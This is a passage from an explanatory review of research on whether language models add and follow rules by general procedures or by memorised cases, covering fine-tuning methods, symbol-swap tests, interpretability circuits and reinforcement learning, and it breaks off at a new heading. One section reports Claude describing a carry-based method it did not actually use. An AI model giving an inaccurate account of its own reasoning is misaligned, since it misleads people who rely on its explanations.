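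The training data did contain indirect evidence about the missing pattern. If the model predicts the wrong value for it, some of its predictions for the following step are also wrong, and training corrects those. Two steps together are enough to determine the correct value. On a related rule, models trained on only one step at a time did no better than always guessing the most common value. Gray's result shows that transformers can infer part of a rule that no neighbouring example supports, provided that training gives them indirect feedback about it. GPT-2 had no such feedback about the removed sums, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

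### Teaching the rule with 59 + 13

Hu and colleagues thought that scratchpads fail because they show what a model should write at each step but not why. For 59 + 13, their scratchpad contains the steps 9 + 3 + 0 = 2 and 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The model has to infer that the third number is the carry and that the 1 of 12 belongs to the next column.

Their alternative, rule-following fine-tuning, puts the rule into the prompt, usually as a short Python program. The training examples then show the model how to go through the program, quoting each line before carrying it out and writing down how the stored values change. Here is a shortened version for 59 + 13:

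| Rule quoted by the model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start with an empty result and a carry of 0 | Result [ ], carry 0 |
| Continue while either number has digits left | [5, 9] and [1, 3] have digits, so continue |
| Take the last digit off each number | 9 and 3, leaving [5] and [1] |
| Add the two digits and the carry | 9 + 3 + 0 = 12 |
| Put the last digit of the total at the front of the result and update the carry | Result [2], carry 1 |
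| Continue while either number has digits left | [5] and [1] have digits, so continue |
| Take the last digit off each number | 5 and 1, leaving [ ] and [ ] |
| Add the two digits and the carry | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Put the last digit of the total at the front of the result and update the carry | Result [7, 2], carry 0 |
| Continue while either number has digits left | Both are empty, so stop |
| If a carry is left, put it at the front | The carry is 0, so the answer is 72 |

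The researchers trained models on sums of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% for the same model trained with a scratchpad. After training on only 100 examples, GPT-3.5 solved over 95% of twelve-digit sums. The method also beat the alternatives on base-9 addition and on joining the last letter of each name in a list.

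Most of the remaining errors were slips in carrying out a step. The models always chose the right line of the program, but sometimes copied a list wrongly. For example, when removing the last digit from [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7], a model occasionally removed the 3 as well. Such slips became more common as the numbers got longer. Hu and colleagues compare them to the mistakes people make when they copy digits or forget to carry.

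The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer quoted the lines of the program as it worked. Leaving the program out of the prompt made little difference and sometimes helped. So the model did not need to read the rule in the prompt, because it had learned from its training examples what to quote. Quoting may help because it keeps the instruction for each step nearby, so the model doesn't have to refer back to distant text.

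Putting a rule in the prompt without fine-tuning had mixed effects. With five examples of rule-following, GPT-3.5 added in base 10 less accurately than when it gave the answer directly. In base 9, rule-following examples worked better than examples with direct answers or scratchpads. A written procedure seems to help a model with an unfamiliar task but make it less accurate on one it has already practised.

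The method requires someone to write a program and a detailed worked example for each task, and its output is very long. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers allowed up to 64 tokens for direct answers, 512 for scratchpads and 4,096 for rule-following. Their evidence that the method leads to rule-based reasoning comes from tests on longer sums, not from removing a square of training examples as in the tests with holes.

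### Following rules on new tasks

If following rules is a general skill, practice on some tasks should help with others. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Single-Task* with 86 tasks, including running short programs, processing numbers and solving logic puzzles. They first trained a model to follow the rules of many tasks, then briefly trained it on a new one.

*Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that used 88 tasks, explains the procedure in more detail. In the first stage, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on 76 tasks with problems of length 1 to 15, where length is the number of times the model has to repeat a loop (for a sum, the number of digits). In the second stage, the models trained on one of the 12 remaining tasks with lengths of 1 to 5, and the researchers tested them on lengths of up to 30. The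 version with 32 billion weights hardly lost any accuracy at length 30. Since no problem in the first stage was longer than 15, the model cannot simply have learned how many times to repeat a loop.

Counting loops was nevertheless a large part of what the models learned. Many of the errors after ordinary rule-following fine-tuning came from stopping too early or failing to stop, and the additional training made these errors smaller. The models also got better at following a new rule after seeing a single worked example. In one task, the rule was written in plain English instead of Python, and the models with the additional training still did better on longer problems, so they had not merely memorised how to execute particular Python commands.

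According to *Beyond Single-Task*, the 32-billion-weight model solved 95% of 30-digit additions after training on sums of up to five digits. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved 72%, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 32%. The comparison shows what targeted training can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about whether the reasoning models know the rule, because they were not specially trained to add and had to choose how to write out the steps.

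### Addition with other symbols

Hu and colleagues' experiment with letters showed that a rule learned with digits may not transfer to other symbols. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on many more models, without training them on the new symbols. They replaced the digits 0 to 9 with *u*, *d*, *a*, *i*, *h*, *v*, *e*, *y*, *r* and *c*. The prompt did not say which digit each letter stood for, but it included the complete addition table for the letters, instructions for adding in columns and two worked examples. In this notation, 59 + 13 becomes *vc* + *di*. The table gives *c* + *i* = *da*, so the solver writes *a* and carries *d*. In the next column, *v* + *d* = *e*, and adding the carried *d* gives *y*, so the answer is *ya*, or 72.

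A solver therefore does not need to know any facts about the letters in advance. Yet accuracy collapsed, as these results in per cent show:

| | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| The 70B Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.2 | 27.2 |
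| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract's figure of at most 7.5% accuracy with symbols holds for only some of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than half of the problems, and the Llama model trained to reason at length did far better than the original.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule. The low scores on letter sums are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because many of the sums use numbers of up to 20 digits. A model that gets each column right 84% of the time would solve only about 7% of 15-digit sums. Qwen2.5 7B solved 29% of the letter sums with up to three digits and almost none of the longer ones. Tokens may also make the task harder, since a model may process several letters as one unit and have to separate them before it can add in columns. Still, a model that adds 15-digit numbers almost perfectly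 in digits can keep track of many columns. The collapse on letters shows that this skill is closely tied to digits, though the models may still have some procedure for adding.

When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy with digits rose from 83% to 97.2%, but its accuracy with letters fell from 0.6% to zero. Fine-tuning it on letter sums instead raised its accuracy with letters to 30.7% and lowered its accuracy with digits to zero. If the training had improved one general procedure, practice in either notation should have helped with the other. However, the model may have scored zero with digits partly because it had learned to answer in letters.

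Another test compared models' answers to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*, which have the same sum. A model that made only random slips would sometimes solve one order and not the other, so Yan and colleagues had models attempt each order ten times. Llama 3.3 70B consistently solved one order and failed the other in 1,771 of 50,000 pairs (3.5%), which is hard to attribute to chance. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only six pairs, although it was far less accurate overall. The order of the numbers therefore affects some models' answers, but it leads to consistent failures in only a small share of sums.

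Stating the rule in the prompt usually lowered accuracy with ordinary digits, as it had for GPT-3.5 in Hu and colleagues' study. This part of the experiment used small models, with 7 to 11 billion weights.

Familiar symbols can cause a different problem if their usual meaning suggests another task. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced digits and operators with words and gave the model a dictionary. With one dictionary, the sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, but a model may answer Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated the problem as addition. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did not, and o1 made this mistake only when the words formed a question with a one-word answer. The dictionary lets a model translate the words into digits and then add in the usual way, so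 the test measures whether the model follows its instructions more than whether it can add in a new notation.

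## What do the computations inside a model look like?

Two models can calculate the same answers in different ways. For example, GPT-3.5's answers to the sums that Hu and colleagues had removed could not show which method it used. If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the calculation. They have done so mostly for addition, and have found general rules, memorised tables and methods that are hard to classify as either.

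### How researchers find and test a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process each token separately. The model's activations are the values these parts produce for a given prompt. A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task.

To find a circuit, researchers change activations and see how the answer changes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 8B two prompts, "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran the first prompt again but replaced the output of one part of the model with that part's output from the second prompt. If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, the part mattered to the calculation. To check the circuit,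 they replaced everything outside it with its average value over many sums. On a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer, the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the right answer, from a model's activations. Probes provide weaker evidence than patching, because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

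### Addition as rotation

Researchers understand the calculation best in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained single-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but failed on the rest. Their accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues failed to produce it when they trained GPT-3 on multiplication.

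The networks had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on the dial, each step is about 3.2 degrees. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two angles with identities such as

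cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score,

score(*c*) = cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* is the angle of one step. The right answer scores 1, but on this dial its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close for a reliable choice. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore used five dials with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The right answer scores 1 on each of them. An answer that is one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five dials count equally, the totals are 5 and about −2.

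When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's calculation, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues used the same test to follow the network's change from memory to rule. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not use the five frequencies, so it must have been answering the training questions from memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, but accuracy on new pairs did not yet improve. That accuracy jumped only in the next phase, when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar setting, their networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit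 efficiency* (2023) also describes such networks as containing one family of circuits that memorises and another that generalises.

The finished network follows a rule by Hu and colleagues' definition, because it solves thousands of sums it has never seen using only the positions of 113 numbers on a few circles and one operation. But the rule works only for remainders after division by 113. Whether a network learns it may depend on the training data, because Hu and colleagues found that when they removed a whole block of pairs from training, accuracy on modular addition fell for the pairs in that block.

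Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can learn different methods from the same sums. Some of their networks used the clock method. Others, especially those without a working attention mechanism, averaged the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve, and so does the midpoint of 10 and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on.

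This method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because all such pairs have the same midpoint. For example, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, but their sums are different. The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When the researchers reduced one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The Pizza algorithm is also a rule for addition, though quite different from the one taught in school.

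### Heuristics and a helix in larger models

Ordinary language models learn to add from text that is mostly about other things. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them: two versions of Llama 3, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5%) were enough for each of the four basic operations. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range slightly more likely. If another neuron did the same for answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts. Many small boosts like these together make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb).

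They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, although a 60% overlap with the expected pattern was enough to count as a match. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. The model had more suitable heuristics for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but they favoured the right answer less strongly.

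Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so researchers could see how the heuristics formed. The heuristics built up gradually, and even the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well depended on them. The researchers found no sign of the change from one mechanism to another that occurs in grokking.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models neither use a robust algorithm nor memorise sums. This seems right, because each heuristic covers many problems, so the model has not stored individual cases, and no sequence of steps guarantees the right answer. However, Llama 3 8B represents any number below 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column addition requires. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with a separate token for each digit may work differently.

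Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent numbers on a helix, or spiral, where the position along the spiral gives the size of the number and the position around it gives properties such as the last digit. More exactly, there are four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding 36 and 59 then works like the clock:

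| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error in the angle could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The other circles help to rule out these wrong answers.

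To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with the values their formula predicts. This made the model favour the right answer almost as strongly as its own activations did (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But they could not find the exact step that combines the two angles, and they say the helix method may be one of several that work in parallel. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than for the other two models, which got about 80%.

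If these models add in this way, they follow a rule, as the small networks do. The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic in one account and reads the ten-number circle in the other. The accounts differ on whether such neurons form a single method or a loose collection. This question is not settled, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

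### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model using units that are easier to interpret, called features. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

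Claude works on 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other looks up the last digit of the answer, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so Claude gets the answer without carrying. A poor estimate can make the answer wrong by exactly ten. For example, an estimate of 88 would have given 85.

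When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features behind its answer were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to calculate by a different process. So a model may describe the schoolbook method without having used it.

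The model has memorised the table of last digits. The table's entries are rules for the units digit rather than solved problems, so they also work for sums that the model has never seen.

Claude also uses these entries outside ordinary arithmetic problems. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The entry for 6 and 9 is active here. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. If Claude had memorised this citation, changing an addition feature should not have changed the year.

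The path that estimates the size is harder to classify, because it neither stores particular sums nor follows an exact procedure. It works for two-digit numbers because an estimate less than five away from the answer is good enough once the last digit is known, but knowing the last digit hardly helps with ten-digit numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. The two paths are good evidence of how Claude solves this kind of sum, but mechanisms that the method does not detect may also contribute.

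### Carrying as an estimate

For longer numbers, a model can't avoid carrying, and it has to carry in an awkward order. It writes the answer from left to right, so it needs to know what to carry into the first column before it has written any of the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a quantity called the carry potential,

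Φ = *r*₁ / 10 + *r*₂ / 100 + *r*₃ / 1,000 + …,

where *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The first digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

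Qwen's activations changed smoothly as Φ increased, as if the model estimated Φ and then rounded it down. Its mistakes occurred mostly where Φ was close to a whole number, and the wrong digit was usually off by one. Wen and colleagues attribute these mistakes to random error in the estimate. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 1.51 would almost never give the wrong carry, but a value of 1.95 would be pushed above 2 about 31% of the time.

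Probes could often read the correct digit from the model's activations even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues also used probes to read the column total and the carry potential separately, and corrected many mistakes by checking whether these values agreed with the digit the model was about to write.

This looks like a rule that the model applies imprecisely. The task requires the carry potential, which depends on the digits of the sum and not on whether a similar sum was in the training data. If other models carry in the same way, some of their mistakes on long sums come from rounding errors rather than a missing rule. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and Wen and colleagues assume that the model nearly always adds the digits within a column correctly.

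### When every answer is one too high

Unlike these studies, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) changed the rules of addition, using a task called off-by-one addition. The prompt contains examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and ends with 3 + 3. A model answers 6 if it uses ordinary addition and 7 if it infers the changed rule. All six open models tested learned to add the extra one, and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

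Ye and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 9B that let it add one to the usual answer when the examples in the prompt do so. At the equals sign of an example such as 1 + 1 = 3, the early layers have already prepared the usual answer, 2. When the model then reads 3, the first group of heads registers the difference. At the final equals sign, the second group retrieves this information from the examples and adds one to the usual answer. The third group appears to combine the results into the final prediction.

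Six heads in the second group were essential for off-by-one addition. With sixteen examples in the prompt, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the output of these six heads with their output from a prompt containing ordinary sums, Gemma gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

The heads also worked outside addition. After a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", a model should answer 3. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' output from the off-by-one task, 4 became more likely. Each head contributes a different part of this change, so that one makes the next number more likely, for example, while another makes the original number less likely. The same six heads also helped Gemma add two instead of one, answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, and shift letters along the alphabet as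 in a cipher.

The model infers the rule "add one to the usual answer" from the prompt and can apply it to different tasks. It probably did not see many sums with this change in training. The model still uses ordinary addition to get the usual answer and then adds one, rather than replacing addition with a new procedure.

This method causes problems in base 8, where the correction needed depends on the digits. Ye and colleagues gave 32 examples of base-8 addition to Gemma and tested it on 100 questions of each of three kinds.

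| Total of the last digits | Example in base 10 | Same sum in base 8 | What must change | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | Nothing | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 48 | 50 | Both digits | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 41 | 43 | Last digit | 14% |

Gemma usually left the base-10 answer unchanged, and always did so when the researchers disabled the six heads. The high score in the first row is therefore little evidence that Gemma can add in base 8. Wu and colleagues had left sums like those in the first row out of their tests.

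In base 8, Gemma therefore does base-10 addition with a correction that it applies too rarely, rather than reciting answers or adding column by column in base 8. Models that understand a changed rule often still give the familiar answer, perhaps because the usual procedure runs first and the correction is not strong or specific enough. GPT-4 may have worked differently in Wu and colleagues' tests, especially when it wrote out its steps. Ye and colleagues' circuit is also incomplete by their own criteria, and they tested only tasks in which the correction is some kind of shift.

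### Rules that work for any word

When a rule involves numbers, a model can always draw on what it has learned about familiar numbers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed this possibility by using random tokens. For example, a prompt might contain "tree cup tree" and "lamp fog lamp", followed by "door ink". The third word repeats the first, so the answer is "door". Under the other rule in the study, the third word repeats the second. After two examples, Llama 3 70B got 95% of these problems right.

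Yang and colleagues found three stages in the calculation. In the early layers, attention heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and record which one it matches, but not the word itself. In the middle layers, other heads use these records to predict that the next word will again match the first. In the later layers, a third set of heads looks up the first word of the new example and produces "door".

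The main test used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. Both "cup fog cup" and "fog cup cup" end in "cup", but the last word repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the rule of the prompt they came from. So these activations represent the word's role rather than the word itself.

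This is the clearest example of a rule in a large language model, since the model can't have memorised answers for random combinations of words. But the rule only requires the model to recognise that two words are the same. In Stevenson and colleagues' puzzles, repetition was also the kind of rule that models could apply in any alphabet.

### Why some models learn the rule

To study how such a mechanism develops, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the same task and varied the training data. To test whether a network represented the roles of words, they replaced the activation for one role with the activation for the other and counted how often the network switched to the answer required by the other rule.

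Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched and failed on new problems, while those trained on 100,000 switched every time. Networks trained with 100 different tokens solved new problems but switched only 5% of the time, so they must have been using some other method. With 500 or more tokens, they nearly always switched. Teaching the networks ten rules instead of two raised the switching rate for 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. Much longer training also raised it, at least part of the way. The networks with few tokens started with a method that did not use roles and later developed one that did, much as in grokking.

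Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token always had the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising the roles. These networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test problems. When the roles were reversed, the networks with 100 tokens failed, but those with many more tokens still succeeded. As with addition in base 9, the difference appeared only when the task was changed.

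The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help with rules of this kind, and also tried a simpler network without attention, but the mechanism still appeared. Design can matter more for other tasks. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks to predict what a measured value would have been under different circumstances. More varied training data helped there too, but the version of their transformer without attention did not learn the task.

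The networks in Li and Webb's study carried out the later steps differently from Llama, so they are not exact models of a large language model. But they may explain why a model can have a rule for one task and rely on narrower methods for another. When the training examples are few or one-sided, memorised associations are enough to predict them, so training does little to favour a more general method.

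## Do longer reasoning and reinforcement learning free models from familiar cases?

Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning make models much less dependent on familiar cases, but don't remove the dependence completely. Models that reason at length make far fewer mistakes on unfamiliar versions of a task than models that answer at once, but many long-reasoning models still do better on the familiar version. Reinforcement learning often prepares a model for changed rules better than training on example answers does. Some of that advantage disappears when the examples are more varied, as one might expect from Li and Webb's experiments with small networks.

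### A card game with new values

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once.

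During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, with the new values given in the prompt. This is a counterfactual task in Wu and colleagues' sense. For the hand king, 6, 5, 3, if the king counts as 10, the answer is 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24. If it counts as 13, that sum gives 27, and the player needs a different answer, such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3).

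The second task was to navigate a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. For both tasks, Chu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. They first fine-tuned it briefly to answer in the right format, then continued training with one of the two methods. The table shows percentage accuracy under the new rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were correct.

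| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The direction is the same in every row, but the paper's title overstates the card game result, since the model still failed on 85% of hands after reinforcement learning. The 1.3% in navigation is suspiciously low. Picking at random from the few permitted moves would score higher, so the fine-tuned model was probably still answering with compass directions.

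In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this kind of error. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt replaced these words with the numbers 1 to 4, Qwen's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

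The researchers then built a fake test, in which the prompt listed the numbers as commands but the game accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the list of commands, which had never changed in training. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the four moves new random names in every training example. Separately, they added written reasoning to the examples. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent.

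| Training | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| Written reasoning, varied prompts | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Ignoring the prompt explains the failure in Sokoban better than the failure in the card game. Varied prompts alone raised success to about 70% when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, but hardly helped when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. With the larger values, the model apparently needed to write out the arithmetic.

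Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning if the data are good enough. But their examples of written reasoning were correct solutions from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim, that a second model can learn by imitation what the first found by trial and error. Their reinforcement learning was also not very successful on Sokoban, where the Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles, making it an easy baseline to beat. With five cards, however, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning did better than the one trained on varied prompts and written reasoning (37% against 23%).

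### Working back to a hidden number

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning on questions that are counterfactual in the causal sense. They object to calling tasks like Wu and colleagues' counterfactual, because a model can solve them by starting from the changed conditions and working forwards. To answer a causal counterfactual, a model first has to work out the hidden conditions that held when the event happened.

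Their questions are about short computer programs. One takes a number *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8. If *x* is above 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *r* × *x* otherwise. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. Suppose *x* was 20 and the program returned 24. What would it have returned if *x* had been 10?

| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Infer the hidden number | 20 + *r* = 24, so *r* = 4 (an *r* of 5 or more would have given at least 100) |
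| Change the input | *x* is now 10, and *r* is still 4 |
| Run the program again | 4 − 10 = −6 |

In the control version, the question states that *r* is 4. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were 25 to 40% less accurate when they had to infer *r*, and their errors consistently came from that first step. Having to infer *r* makes the question harder, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence of memorisation.

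The training experiment is more relevant to whether models rely on cases or rules. Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on programs built from "if" and "else", like the one above. They then tested the models on programs with loops or several hidden numbers, and on word problems. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning improved performance on the familiar kind of program by about 40%, but made the models less accurate on the other problems. Reinforcement learning multiplied accuracy on the new kinds of program by 1.5 to 2 and also helped with the word problems.

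Supervised fine-tuning failed here even though the training examples included reasoning steps. The cause may be too little variety, because all the training programs came from 15 combinations of templates and code blocks. But reinforcement learning used the same family of programs, and its benefits did carry over. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the data, at least for small models.

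### Reasoning models under changed rules

Models trained with reinforcement learning can still fail to follow a rule they are given. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two such models, with 7 and 3 billion weights, on problems whose rules contradict known facts. They scored 41.2% and 36.0%, compared with 74.8% and 64.2% on a balanced set of problems. The paper concludes, partly from the models' chains of thought, that they recite learned facts instead of applying the new rule. The lower scores alone would not establish this, because contrary rules may also make a problem harder.

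*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed models pictures of chess boards with altered starting positions and asked them to count the pieces. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, were each right more than 26% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without extended reasoning, were right less than 10%. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and even the reasoning models were not very accurate. The models may also have had trouble seeing the pieces, a problem Wu and colleagues avoided by describing chess openings in text.

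Liu and colleagues' comparison of base 10 with base 7 is the closest to a repeat of Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test. Their eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, left 40% of base-7 multiplications unsolved after 32 attempts. Some failed abruptly as the numbers grew. For example, a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 6% of three-digit multiplications unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. Each attempt was limited to 10,240 tokens, so some of the longer calculations may have been cut off.

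The smallest model's results depended heavily on the number of attempts. It got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on the first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. It could therefore solve nearly every problem, but not reliably, which is of little help to a user who doesn't know which of the 32 answers is correct.

A model with room to write out its steps could also avoid calculating in base 7 by converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. For 35 + 26 in base 7, it would convert 35 to twenty-six and 26 to twenty, add them to get forty-six, and write forty-six as 64, because it is 6 × 7 + 4. This general method always works if the model makes no mistakes, but it depends on the familiar version of the task, and the conversions add steps. A model that uses it can score highly in base 7 and still be slower and more error-prone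 there than in base 10. OpenAI's o1-preview, which needed more tokens for rare ciphers than for common ones, may have had a similar problem.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

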